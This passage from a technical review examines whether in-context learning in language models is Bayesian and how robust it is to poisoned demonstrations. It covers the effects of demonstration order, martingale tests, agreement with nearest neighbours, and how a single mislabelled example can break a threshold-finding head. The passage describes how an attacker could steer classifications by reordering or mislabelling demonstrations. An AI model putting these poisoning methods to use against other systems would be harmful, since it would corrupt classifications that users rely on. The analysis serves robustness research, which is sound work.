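Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also tested a network whose output can't depend on the order of the demonstrations, because it first averages a summary of each one. It was less accurate than the transformers even on ordinary prompts, and more erratic after the smaller shift. Making a model insensitive to order can therefore reduce accuracy, at least with this design.

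An attacker who can reorder demonstrations has some influence over the model's classifications without altering, adding or removing any demonstrations. Learning-theory bounds expressed as a number of poisoned examples don't cover this influence, because they assume that an attacker who poisons no examples has none. A defender can easily stop the attacker from choosing the order by shuffling the demonstrations at random after the attacker can no longer change them, although the shuffled order may still be a poor one.

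### Whether predictions are Bayesian

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible rule and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. Nobody can read a language model's prior directly, so a test has to rely on something true of every prior. One such property concerns predictions about future predictions. Let $p_n$ be the probability of Positive for a given query after $n$ examples. If the learner treats the order of examples as irrelevant and draws the next example from its own predictions, then on average

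$$\mathbb{E}\left[p_{n+1}\right] = p_n$$

A sequence of probabilities is a *martingale* if the expected next value, given the values so far, equals the current one. Suppose a model gives Positive a probability of 0.6. It then generates a label for a similar review, which is Positive 60% of the time, and adds it to the context. If the probability rises to 0.7 after a Positive and falls to 0.45 after a Negative, the average is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.6$, and the model passes the test. If the probability rises to 0.8 after a Positive and still falls to 0.45 after a Negative, the average is 0.66, so the model has become more confident on average without receiving any outside information.

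In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) derived statistical checks from this property and found violations in language models of that time. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. Falck et al. concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

That conclusion is compatible with the close fit of Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which describes how beliefs change on average, not whether each update is consistent. Their formula also departs from the simplest Bayesian account because later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. A Bayesian might discount later examples this way after concluding that they all came from one source, but not while treating them as independent.

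The first few planted examples have the most effect, which helps an attacker who can plant only a few. The prior usually hinders the attacker because it favors the true rule before the model sees any demonstrations, an effect the PAC theorems don't include.

A failed martingale test suggests a further danger when a model labels a long batch in one prompt, because its own labels become context for later items. In a Bayesian learner these labels would cause no drift on average, but a model that becomes more confident after its own answers enter the context could amplify a small early shift. Xie and Alanwar found that replacing a model's earlier verdicts changed many of its later decisions, which is compatible with such amplification, but they did not test whether the effect accumulates in a direction an attacker could choose.

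### Agreement with ordinary classifiers

If in-context learning resembles a familiar algorithm, the two should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Narnoli and Surdeanu compared each language model with two classifiers that used the same demonstrations. The nearest-neighbors classifier chose the most common label among the retrieved demonstrations. The other classifier was a logistic regression trained by gradient descent on word frequencies.

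They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of queries that receive the same label from both classifiers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance.

Two accurate classifiers will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. The last column of the table estimates their kappa in that case, given these accuracies and assuming that the classes are equally common and the errors evenly spread. The figures are for GPT-4o-mini with ten demonstrations.

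| Dataset | Nearest neighbors, accuracy | GPT-4o-mini, accuracy | Measured kappa | Kappa expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 88% | 89% | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| News Category | 82% | 87% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| SST-2 | 72% | 92% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| SemEval-2019 | 46% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| AuTexTification (human or machine-written text) | 59% | 58% | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Agreement clearly exceeds this estimate on AG News and SemEval-2019, but barely exceeds it on the other datasets. Texts with mistaken or debatable labels could also explain the excess, since they would make both classifiers "wrong" in the same way. Comparing accuracies alone can mislead. On AuTexTification, the two classifiers differ by one point in accuracy but agree little more often than chance.

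Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute the differences between datasets to the relevance of the demonstrations. They had people and models judge whether each demonstration was relevant to its query. Agreement with nearest neighbors was higher on datasets with more relevant demonstrations. For human judgments and GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.73 with ten demonstrations and 0.80 with 20. Neither correlation is statistically significant by the usual test, which requires about 0.81 with only six datasets. Relevant demonstrations also make both classifiers more accurate, which raises kappa by itself. For future work, they propose a better test that would keep the model and dataset fixed and swap good demonstrations for bad ones.

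When the demonstrations were poor, the models answered much as they did without any. This fallback explains why GPT-4o-mini was 20 points more accurate than nearest neighbors on SST-2. An attacker who supplies most of the retrieved demonstrations controls a nearest-neighbor vote, but to control a language model's answer, they must also overcome the model's own knowledge. This protection largely disappears on tasks the model knows little about.

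Agreement was slightly higher with nearest neighbors than with logistic regression, for example 0.87 against 0.84 on 50 AG News queries. This is weak evidence about the mechanism because the two classifiers used different information. A sentence-embedding model chose the neighbors, while logistic regression used only word frequencies from a handful of texts.

The decision boundaries that Zhao, Nguyen and Grover mapped don't closely match those of logistic regression or nearest neighbors. Logistic regression on two numbers always gives a straight boundary. Nearest neighbors gives a jagged one, but points well inside a class still get the right label because all their neighbors belong to that class. The language models' regions are broken up, so a query can be far from the other class and still get the wrong label. A defender therefore can't treat distance from the boundary as a margin of safety,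 and an attacker might find a harmful query, or a harmless-looking edit, almost anywhere. However, the maps come from numbers written as text, and models may classify film reviews more smoothly than pairs of coordinates.

### Learning from wrong labels

In *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared two ways for the same model to learn from 16 examples. They either put the examples in the prompt or used them to fine-tune the model's weights. They then replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. The table gives macro-F1 scores averaged over six datasets, first with correct labels and then with every label wrong. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and weights all classes equally.

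| Model | Fine-tuned | In context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, 774 million parameters | 47.1 → 28.9 | 37.9 → 29.4 |
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | 45.6 → 28.0 | 40.0 → 33.5 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 44.8 → 25.4 | 47.3 → 29.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is less sensitive to wrong labels than fine-tuning is. For the two smaller models, part of the difference arises because they learned less from correct labels in context, so their performance had less room to fall. GPT-J learned about as much in context as it did from fine-tuning, and wrong labels lowered its performance by 17.9 points in context and 19.4 after fine-tuning. These models are old, but the trend gives no reason to expect that larger models are protected from wrong labels in context because their weights stay fixed.

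Fine-tuning and in-context learning differed more clearly when the labels were imbalanced. With 15 examples of one class and one of the other, GPT-J's average score on two-class tasks was 34.3 after fine-tuning, about what a classifier gets on balanced data by always giving the same label. With in-context learning, the average was 53.5, no worse than with balanced examples. An attacker who fills a prompt with correct examples of one class may therefore gain less than conventional training would suggest. The single example of the other class could be important, because the models in Liu's experiment failed completely when every demonstration had the same label.

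Small trained transformers tolerate random label errors in some experiments but not in others. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, a one-matrix linear model tolerated them, even while reproducing the wrong labels, because it averages over all its demonstrations. Its accuracy stayed near 50% when the classes were much closer together and the query labels also contained errors. The same project tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on similar tasks by asking for the labels of demonstrations that had been removed from the prompt. This measures prediction, so it can't show whether these models also fit wrong labels.

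The threshold-finding head of Le and colleagues doesn't average in this way. In their task, inputs below the threshold are positive, and the head estimates the threshold as

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{\lambda y_i + \mu x_i}}{\sum_i e^{\lambda y_i + \mu x_i}}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Training makes $\lambda$ and $\mu$ large, so nearly all the weight goes to the largest positive input. With correct labels this is an excellent estimate, because the largest positive lies just below the threshold.

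Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the largest genuine positive is 0.49, and one input at 0.95 is wrongly labeled positive. With $\mu = 40$, the value in one of their tests, the false positive outweighs the genuine one by a factor of $e^{40 \times 0.46}$, or about 100 million. The estimated threshold rises to about 0.95, so 45% of evenly spread queries get the wrong label. Empirical risk minimization would ignore the false label, since moving the boundary to 0.95 would misclassify every genuine negative between 0.5 and 0.95.

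More demonstrations make the problem of wrong labels worse. If each label has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one false positive above 0.5 is 39% with 100 demonstrations and over 99% with 1,000. Le and colleagues found that randomly flipping labels at this rate caused large errors that persisted as the context grew, but that flips confined to a narrow band around the threshold did little harm.

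The head was pretrained only on correct labels, so pretraining did not teach it to discount false ones. The proof that the head is accurate also assumes correct labels. These noise experiments are exploratory and use a model with two parameters, but they show that a transformer can match the ideal learner on clean data and still fail when one label is false. Good performance on clean demonstrations is therefore not evidence of robustness to poisoned ones.

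### Guarantees that don't carry over

The classical bound on overall error when an attacker adds correctly labeled examples assumes a learner that fits all its examples with a rule from a class of limited VC dimension. A language model may instead keep to its prior when the examples disagree with it, and irregular decision boundaries are not evidence of a simple class. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a language model's error would be small after such an attack, though it could be. The results on which classes resist tailored clean-label attacks also hold for particular learners, so they have the same limitation.

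Rejectron's guarantee also doesn't apply to an unmodified language model. The algorithm has to search for other rules that agree with every training example, and nobody can list the rules a language model might follow. For a similar reason, proofs that some learners and some linear transformers tolerate random label errors don't establish that a given language model does, so experimenters have to measure its tolerance.

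Kearns and Li's lower limit on error under malicious noise applies to any learner that can only use the examples to tell the candidate rules apart. A model that learned to recognize praise in pretraining can have a lower error than this limit when it classifies film reviews. Pretraining helps little when the task is unfamiliar and the labels are arbitrary codes, so the limit is a more realistic guide in that case.

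The table compares the predictions with the evidence.

| Prediction | Observation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls toward the lowest possible value as examples are added | Accuracy usually rises, then levels off, sometimes by ten demonstrations | Partly supported; the lowest possible error is unknown |
| Randomly flipped labels don't matter once the texts identify the task | Often true at moderate rates, but flipping every label can reverse answers | Holds only in limited cases |
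| The rule learned doesn't depend on where the inputs lie | Small regression transformers get worse under a moderate shift and fail under a large one | Contradicted in small models |
| The choice of symbols doesn't matter | Pythia models do worse with rare tokens | Contradicted |
| The order of independent examples doesn't matter | Accuracy changes with order, usually by a few points in recent models | Contradicted |
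| Predictions form a martingale | Models from 2024 and earlier violate it | Contradicted; newer models need testing |
| Evidence accumulates against a prior | A formula with diminishing returns predicts held-out behavior well | Supported as a description of average behavior |
| Answers match those of nearest neighbors | Agreement is strong on AG News but often little more than accuracy alone would produce | Weakly supported |
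| A simple task produces a simple boundary | Boundaries are ragged even when a straight line would separate the classes | Contradicted for points written as numbers |
| A learner that is accurate on clean data tolerates a few random label errors | An averaging model does; a threshold-finding head fails with 1% of labels wrong | Depends on the rule the model has learned |
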